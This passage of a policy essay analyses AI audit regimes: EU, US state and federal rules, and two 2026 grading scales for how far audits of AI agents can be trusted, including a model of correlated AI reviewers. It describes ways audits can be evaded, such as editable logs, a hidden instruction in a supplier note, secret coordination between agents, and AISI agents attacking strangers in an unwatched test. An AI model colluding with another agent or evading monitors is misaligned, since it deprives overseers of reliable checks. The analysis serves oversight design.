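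The EU's AI Act does not require most high-risk systems to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks compliance. A company that makes hiring software assesses its own product, although New York requires an independent auditor for the same kind of tool. Notified bodies are mainly required in two cases. The developer of a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs one unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards. For products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the existing notified body also checks the AI. The developer normally chooses its notified body, but for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

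An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. Systems on the act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A coding agent or a web-browsing agent isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own, so most of the agents discussed so far would not need assessment by a notified body even after those dates.

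General-purpose models come under different rules. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, but the act lets developers do this themselves. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply, commits them to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early (the code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

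Signatories send the EU's AI Office any reports from these evaluators, or explain why there are none, so a public body sees more than the summary that Illinois requires. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers that break the act. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

### The White House Accord and the federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promise to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

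The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what it intends, so a monitor designed to catch half of all break-in attempts would meet this standard if it caught half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet and agree on standards themselves. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators show that the promise can lead to action, but also that a company has wide discretion over what that action is.

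Congress hadn't replaced the pledge with a law by 1 December. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The duties would vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

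The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits, among other matters (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

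Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in January, she will have to reintroduce it.

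### Private auditors or public inspectors

SB 315 and the Code of Practice leave most of the checking to auditors or evaluators that the company chooses, and the government at most sets rules for them. The main argument for this approach is that few people have the skill to examine a frontier model well, and many of them already work at organisations such as METR and Apollo, or at companies that pay far more than a state agency. Private auditors also see several developers' systems and can apply what they learn from one to the others. A government that supervises the auditors needs a much smaller staff than one that inspects every company.

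But Gujarat's false reports also came from private auditors under public supervision. SB 813 and SB 315 both forbid pay that depends on the result, but auditors who hope to be rehired the next year still have a reason to please the client. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted the random assignment, central funding and repeat checks used in Gujarat's trial. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so someone could recheck it, but the agency's stated power to investigate begins when it receives a report of a violation. New York's experience suggests that the agency will receive very few reports.

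Public inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business. The law can give them the power to enter premises, demand documents and stop a release, and they don't need to negotiate over which employees they may talk to.

But a government can hire too few inspectors or the wrong ones. New York's department, a public inspector, found one violation where the comptroller found 17. AISI is also a public body, and its agents attacked strangers during a test that its staff weren't watching. Politics could also affect inspections. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a company in such a dispute may not trust the same government to judge its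 compliance fairly, and a company on better terms might get an easier inspection.

Some proposals combine government oversight with outside audits. Anthropic's draft bill, which CNA describes, citing a Politico report, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent danger within 72 hours, though the labs would still pay the evaluators. Policy analyst Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, plus independent audits before a release.

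The evidence so far probably favours private auditors whom a public body assigns and rechecks. This would keep the auditors' expertise while removing the audited company's power to choose its auditor. The public body need not be large, at least for frontier developers. If an Illinois-style law covered ten companies, repeating a fifth of their annual audits would mean two a year. However, the recheckers would have to be as skilled as the auditors and independent of them, which is hard in a field this small. The approach would also do little to prevent political interference, since officials could pressure the body that assigns the auditors.

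### Whether a community can supply the criterion

None of these laws or pledges lets Wikipedia's editors or the kernel's maintainers write a rule that an auditor must apply. The Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risks, Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation, and under the Accord the companies develop the standards among themselves. The Accord's promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" would protect a community's servers, but it doesn't cover an agent that submits a patch without the required label.

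SB 813 offers communities a limited role. California's agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and it may consult civil society organisations and other stakeholders. A group of open-source maintainers could ask to take part, but the discussions would be more about what makes a good auditor than which norms an agent should follow.

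AB 1405 covers only audits tied to state law, so it would not cover an audit of an agent against the kernel's disclosure rule alone. A volunteer could therefore do such an audit without registering or paying a fee. A community could also use the law's list of report contents, particularly the section on gaps in access, in its own agreements with operators.

The EU's code comes closest to covering community norms in its copyright chapter, which commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when they collect training data from the web. The site's owner writes that file and can change it at any time, so the criterion comes from outside the company. But the commitment to bring in independent evaluators is in the chapter on safety and security and covers only systemic risks, so nobody has to audit whether the crawlers follow robots.txt. The robots.txt commitment also wouldn't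 settle Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity, which concerned pages fetched to answer a user's question, not for training. A company can avoid the commitment altogether by signing only the safety chapter, as xAI did in 2025.

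## Two proposals for grading how far an audit can be trusted

Two audit firms could both satisfy Illinois' law after doing very different amounts of work, and someone reading their reports would have no common scale for comparing them. Two papers from 2026 propose such scales. In January, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which grades how deeply the auditor looked. In September, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander published *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which they revised in October. Its scale grades how independent the auditor, the tools and the evidence were. Neither paper is about community norms, but both scales could describe an audit against them.

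### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level includes all the access of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see and do | What they should be able to catch | Rough cost |
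|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off; read some internal documents; interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | See part of the system's internal workings, samples of training logs and past incidents; interview staff across the company; repeat some of its tests | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
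| AAL-3, high | Years | See everything, including weights and internal messages about safety; examine any system or decision; monitor changes automatically | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check the hardware and tamper-evident logs; inspect sites unannounced; use several separately chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

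The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself, and confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor still has to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. An AAL-4 audit should hold up even against a company that has great resources and uses every opportunity to cheat.

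Suppose a company claims that its coding agent always discloses its work. An AAL-1 auditor could run the agent on private copies of a few projects and read the company's disclosure policy. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's disclosure tests and ask engineers what happens when the agent fails one. An AAL-3 auditor could look at all the company's other agents, including those that only employees use.

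That wider view matters because a correct finding about one system can give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. The company may have a well-behaved public agent and an internal version with broader permissions. Someone may change the agent's tools or standing instructions after the test. Two components may be safe separately but not together. The company may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

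Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies, which they suggest might be those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would suit parties that have little trust in each other, such as the US and China checking compliance with an AI safety agreement.

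A weakness of the scale is that each level combines time, access, methods and rules on independence. An auditor who gets complete access for one week doesn't fit any row of the table, and readers can't tell from a single number which part of an audit fell short.

### What outside testers were getting

Brundage and colleagues described a large gap between these levels and current practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. The few with early access seldom got it more than a few weeks before a release, and often had only days to test. Hardly any evaluators saw training data or a model's internal activity. Evaluators mostly tested models rather than how companies made safety decisions, and companies often changed a system without letting evaluators test it again. Each developer negotiated its own confidential contracts. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside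 testers without naming them.

Even simple tests ran into trouble because a company might update its model halfway through, or switch to a weaker version without notice when its servers were busy. An auditor counting missing disclosure tags would then unknowingly mix results from two different agents.

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of practice at the time, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. The terms of METR's later work at Anthropic go well beyond AAL-1 but probably fall short of AAL-3, because they put some subjects off limits, whereas an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything.

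### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

The cost figures are loose estimates, given with "very high uncertainty." If they are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit would cost a company just above Illinois' $500 million threshold about 0.2% of its annual revenue, which seems affordable. The burden would be much heavier for a startup, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might give up on launching a product. Automation could lower the price, but auditors may also need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow.

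Open-source maintainers couldn't pay $300,000 to find out whether an agent follows a rule to disclose its work. Auditing that one rule should cost far less, because it doesn't require testing the agent's hacking ability or reviewing how the company makes decisions.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because the material that would convince an outsider is often what the company most wants to protect. Some of the remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing* are ordinary, such as having auditors work on site, giving them monitored laptops, and dividing the secrets among several auditors. Others are technical, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. These proofs currently take too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's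 tests from the company, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

There are also very few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessment of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in AI companies. Their paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose theirs. A recent employee of an AI company could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. The paper also suggests training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills.

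Demand could also grow faster than the supply of good auditors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. AVERI, a think tank he co-founded to promote audits of frontier AI, has ties to the industry. Its funders include AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, though Brundage states that no single donor provides most of its money. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors who work for AIUC and others who work for METR and Apollo, which could gain work if audits became standard. These interests would matter more in a verdict on a particular company than in a scale that anyone can examine and apply.

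Brundage and colleagues require funding from someone other than the auditee only at AAL-3 and above. They list insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run pool as possible sources but don't choose among them. The central fund in Gujarat's trial resembles the regulator-run pool.

### Three grades for independence

Rules on independence mostly concern who controls and pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's Local Law 144 and ISO/IEC 42006 cover only these two things. But an auditor who takes no money from the auditee can still use the auditee's AI model to judge the evidence, or rely on logs that the auditee can edit. Their protocol therefore gives each audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

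| Grade | Control: who runs the auditor? | Components: what does the auditor's AI share with the agent? | Evidence: who could alter it without detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators check their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or model provider, who controls the logs |
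| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools are different | A provider that fakes a record before signing it |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component; for example, the auditor uses a fixed program that anyone can rerun | Someone who has broken the secure hardware |

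The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a company seeking a pass it doesn't deserve needs to exploit only one weakness.

If the company won't reveal which components its agent uses, the components grade can't be higher than 1, since the auditor may unknowingly be using the same ones. If a person repeats a check by hand, that check gets a 3 for components. Whatever the grades, a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it.

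These rules can give useful work a low grade. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack established a great deal, but it would probably get 0 overall because one of the attacking models did most of the reading.

### How to make a log hard to alter

Suppose an operator has told its coding agent to leave off the disclosure tag, and wants to delete that instruction from the log before an audit. If the operator keeps the log only on its own server, it can do this without anyone knowing.

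A signed log makes it harder to alter entries undetected. Each entry carries a code that depends on both its text and a secret key, so changing the text makes the code invalid. But whoever holds the key can change an entry and sign the new version.

Outside witnessing prevents that. At regular intervals, the operator's software computes a short fingerprint of the whole log and sends it to outsiders. If the operator later changes even one letter, the log no longer matches the fingerprint. The outsiders don't need to read the log, so its contents stay private. A log that is both signed and witnessed gets an evidence grade of 2.

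The operator could still write a false entry, sign it and send off its fingerprint. Ruling this out requires running the agent in a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor issues a signed statement identifying the exact code running there, and the key for signing the log never leaves the sealed area. This setup, called attested execution, earns a 3 because a valid entry can only have come from the identified code. It doesn't prove that the code behaved well. If the agent contains an instruction to omit the tag, its log will be authentic and the tag will still be missing.

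An authentic record can also be incomplete. Joel Hillier, whose company Certisyn provides verification services, tried Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades on the company's register of 3,413 public web addresses. He had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record would be valid but cover only the beginning of the page.

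Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted Hillier's remedy in their revised paper. Each record that an opinion depends on should state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it excludes and why. If a record omits this information, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. Otherwise, an operator with three coding agents could hand over a perfect log from the best-behaved one. The operator could also misstate what the log covers, so the auditor should check that statement against a separate record where one exists, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

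### Why nine AI reviewers may be worth only two

The components grade matters because similar AI systems tend to miss the same things. Suppose an agent misses 10% of the faults in its work and an AI auditor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share is higher:

```
both miss = pA × pB + ρ × √( pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB) )
```

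Here pA and pB are the two reviewers' miss rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.44, the share of faults that both reviewers miss is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, which is five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the 0.44 from a study by Guneet Kohli, who found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. For n reviewers with the same correlation between each pair, the formula is:

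```
independent reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
                      = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2
```

Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.3 here. But Kohli's judges scored AI-generated text rather than auditing agents, so the correlation between auditors could be quite different.

"Worth two" describes how much the panel steadies an average verdict. It doesn't establish how many faults would get past all nine, which depends on why they miss the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which a component that the reviewers share with the agent sometimes makes all of them miss a fault:

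```
γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γc)
p = γ + (1 − γ) × q
```

In this model, γc is the chance that one shared component causes a joint miss, ∏ means multiplying over all the shared components, and γ is the chance that at least one of them causes a joint miss. A reviewer can also miss a fault for unrelated reasons, with probability q, and p is its total miss rate. As an invented example, if a shared model causes joint misses on 3% of faults and a shared tool on 1%, γ is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4%. Adding reviewers with the same model and tool can't bring the share of escaped faults below that 4%.

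For Kohli's panel, this floor would be about 4.6%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that another explanation fits the same correlation. If the correlation arises because some faults are harder to find than others, rather than from a shared component, only about 0.9% of faults would get past all nine reviewers. The two explanations give the same results for pairs of reviewers, so researchers would have to test panels of at least three to tell them apart.

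An older experiment suggests that difficult cases can cause shared failures even without shared components. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently from the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. An auditor who switches to another company's model should therefore expect fewer shared misses, but still some.

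### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an imaginary agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that don't match. The company's internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the operator or model provider could edit. The audit scores 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence.

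They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of the faults the second agent catches. The rest is arithmetic:

```
shared misses:         γ = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09
other misses:          q = (0.10 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.011
both miss:             0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901
second agent catches:  1 − 0.0901 / 0.10 ≈ 0.099
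team reports:          0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 0.059
```

For every 1,000 faults that the first agent missed, the second would catch about 99 and the team would report about 59. If the second agent's misses were independent of the first's, it would catch 900 and the team would report 540.

The paper repeats this for eight kinds of audit and four faults: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent from flagging a problem, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the two agents. These are the resulting chances that an audit finds and reports a fault the first agent missed:

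| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
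| Outside firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, editable logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

In this model, a company gains much more by giving its own audit team different tools and better records than by hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent, so a buyer who considered only who pays the auditor would make the wrong choice.

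Nobody has measured these rates on a real agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs, and their computer simulation checks only the arithmetic. When they vary the share of common-cause misses from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Some inputs have an indirect basis. The assumed share of common-cause misses is 46% for a components grade of 2, which comes from Kohli's panel, and 5% for a grade of 3, which is the top of the range that an industrial safety standard expects for electronics of diverse design. The 90% assumed for agents from the same family has no such source.

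The zeros come from assuming that an auditor without tamper-evident logs has no trace of a rewritten log or secret coordination to examine, and they would stay the same if those numbers changed. A real audit team might notice a payment in the bank's records that the log no longer explains. The model also leaves out any testing by the people on the team, so 5.9% is what the second agent adds, not a success rate for internal audit.

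The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect. But in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment, false accusations would have far outnumbered true ones at realistic rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander now ask auditors to publish a false-alarm rate alongside any measured detection rate. For example, Certisyn's instrument raised no false alarms in 60 clean cases, but by the 3/n rule its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

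### Whether the lowest grade should decide

The lowest-grade rule does not fully match the model behind it. The model multiplies the chance of catching a fault by the chance of reporting it, and counts the result as zero if the evidence is too weak. Several moderate weaknesses can therefore lower the result more than one serious weakness, but the rule counts only the worst of the three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule on all 64 combinations of grades, comparing it with how likely an audit is to find the fault it is worst at finding. Averaging the three grades made an audit look better than it was in 92.2% of cases, while taking the lowest grade did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated 15.6% of audits but understated 34.4%, compared with 23.4% understated by the lowest grade. This is a good argument against averaging, at least within the model. The case for the lowest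 grade over multiplication is weaker, and is mostly that the lowest grade is easy to read and shows which weakness needs fixing.

Audits with the same overall grade can have very different chances of finding a fault. Within grade 1, the chance of finding the hardest fault ranges from 0% to 51.6%. An audit with a higher grade can also be worse. The internal team with different components and attested records gets a 1, but in the table it does better on three of the four faults than the suggested minimum for high-risk uses, which gets a 2.

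That counterexample also depends on the paper's modeling assumptions. The internal team's auditor combines models from several vendors with a fixed program that matches invoices. The program does not detect hidden instructions or secret coordination, and the paper assumes that the mix of models has only 5% common-cause misses on those faults. If the mix does no better on them than an ordinary model from another vendor, the team's chance of finding them falls from 51.6% to 30.6%, below the suggested minimum.

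Grades on different scales aren't comparable. Nothing shows that a 2 for control is as strong as a 2 for evidence, and splitting one scale into finer steps would change overall grades even if the audits stayed the same. The argument that a company will exploit a single weakness also assumes that the company wants to cheat. An honest company's logs may be accurate even if they are editable, and a low grade then makes the audit look worse than it is. Caution is reasonable because the auditor usually can't tell whether a company is honest, but the grade shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many violations the audit missed.

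Ghanem and Al-Bander accept most of these limits. They treat the lowest of the three grades as a summary and require auditors to publish all three. They describe their minimum grades for different uses as placeholders until someone tests them on real agents with planted faults. Someone independent also has to assign the grades. Certisyn gave itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence, and Hillier noted that a self-assigned grade is a claim with a control grade of 0.

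### Putting the two scales together

An auditor can report both an assurance level and the three grades, because an auditor can see a lot of evidence without knowing whether it is genuine. For example, an AAL-2 audit might last six months and cover thousands of logs. But if the operator could have edited the logs and the auditor read them with the agent's own model, the components grade would be 0 and the evidence grade at most 1.

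The scales partly overlap. AAL-3 already requires someone other than the auditee to pay the auditor, along with cryptographic proof of where logs came from, and AAL-4 adds hardware checks. AAL-4 also calls for audit teams that share no dependencies with one another, but no level has a rule about AI components that the auditor shares with the auditee. The components grade therefore adds the most to an assurance level.

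Brundage and colleagues wrote the assurance levels for companies that build frontier models, and explicitly leave out those that only deploy other companies' models. Many operators of coding agents are in that second group. An auditor could still borrow the headings and describe the time spent, the access obtained and the statements accepted on trust, without claiming a level. For an invented audit of the kernel's disclosure rule, the front page might contain:

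| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Kernel page on AI coding assistants, version of 15 September 2026 |
| Depth | Four weeks; agent logs and two staff interviews; operator's list of its agents accepted on trust |
| Control | 3: the platform appointed and paid the auditor and required access |
| Components | 3: a short program searched for the tag, and people read the logs |
| Evidence | 1: the operator could have edited the logs |
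| Coverage | All patches sent by the operator's staff in the last two weeks of September; no exclusions |

The operator can't rewrite other people's copies of the public mailing list, but the audit opinion also relies on the operator's logs. The weakest record determines the evidence grade, so the whole audit gets a 1. The next audit could get a 2 if the operator signed its logs and sent the platform a fingerprint of them every day, which would take very little work.

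Neither scale assesses whether the auditor is checking for the right rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance", and Brundage and colleagues treat the auditor's standard as separate from the assurance level. For example, Kubernetes forbids Assisted-by lines in commit messages, but an auditor with top grades could mistakenly check that an agent had included them, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had done so in every commit message it wrote for the project.
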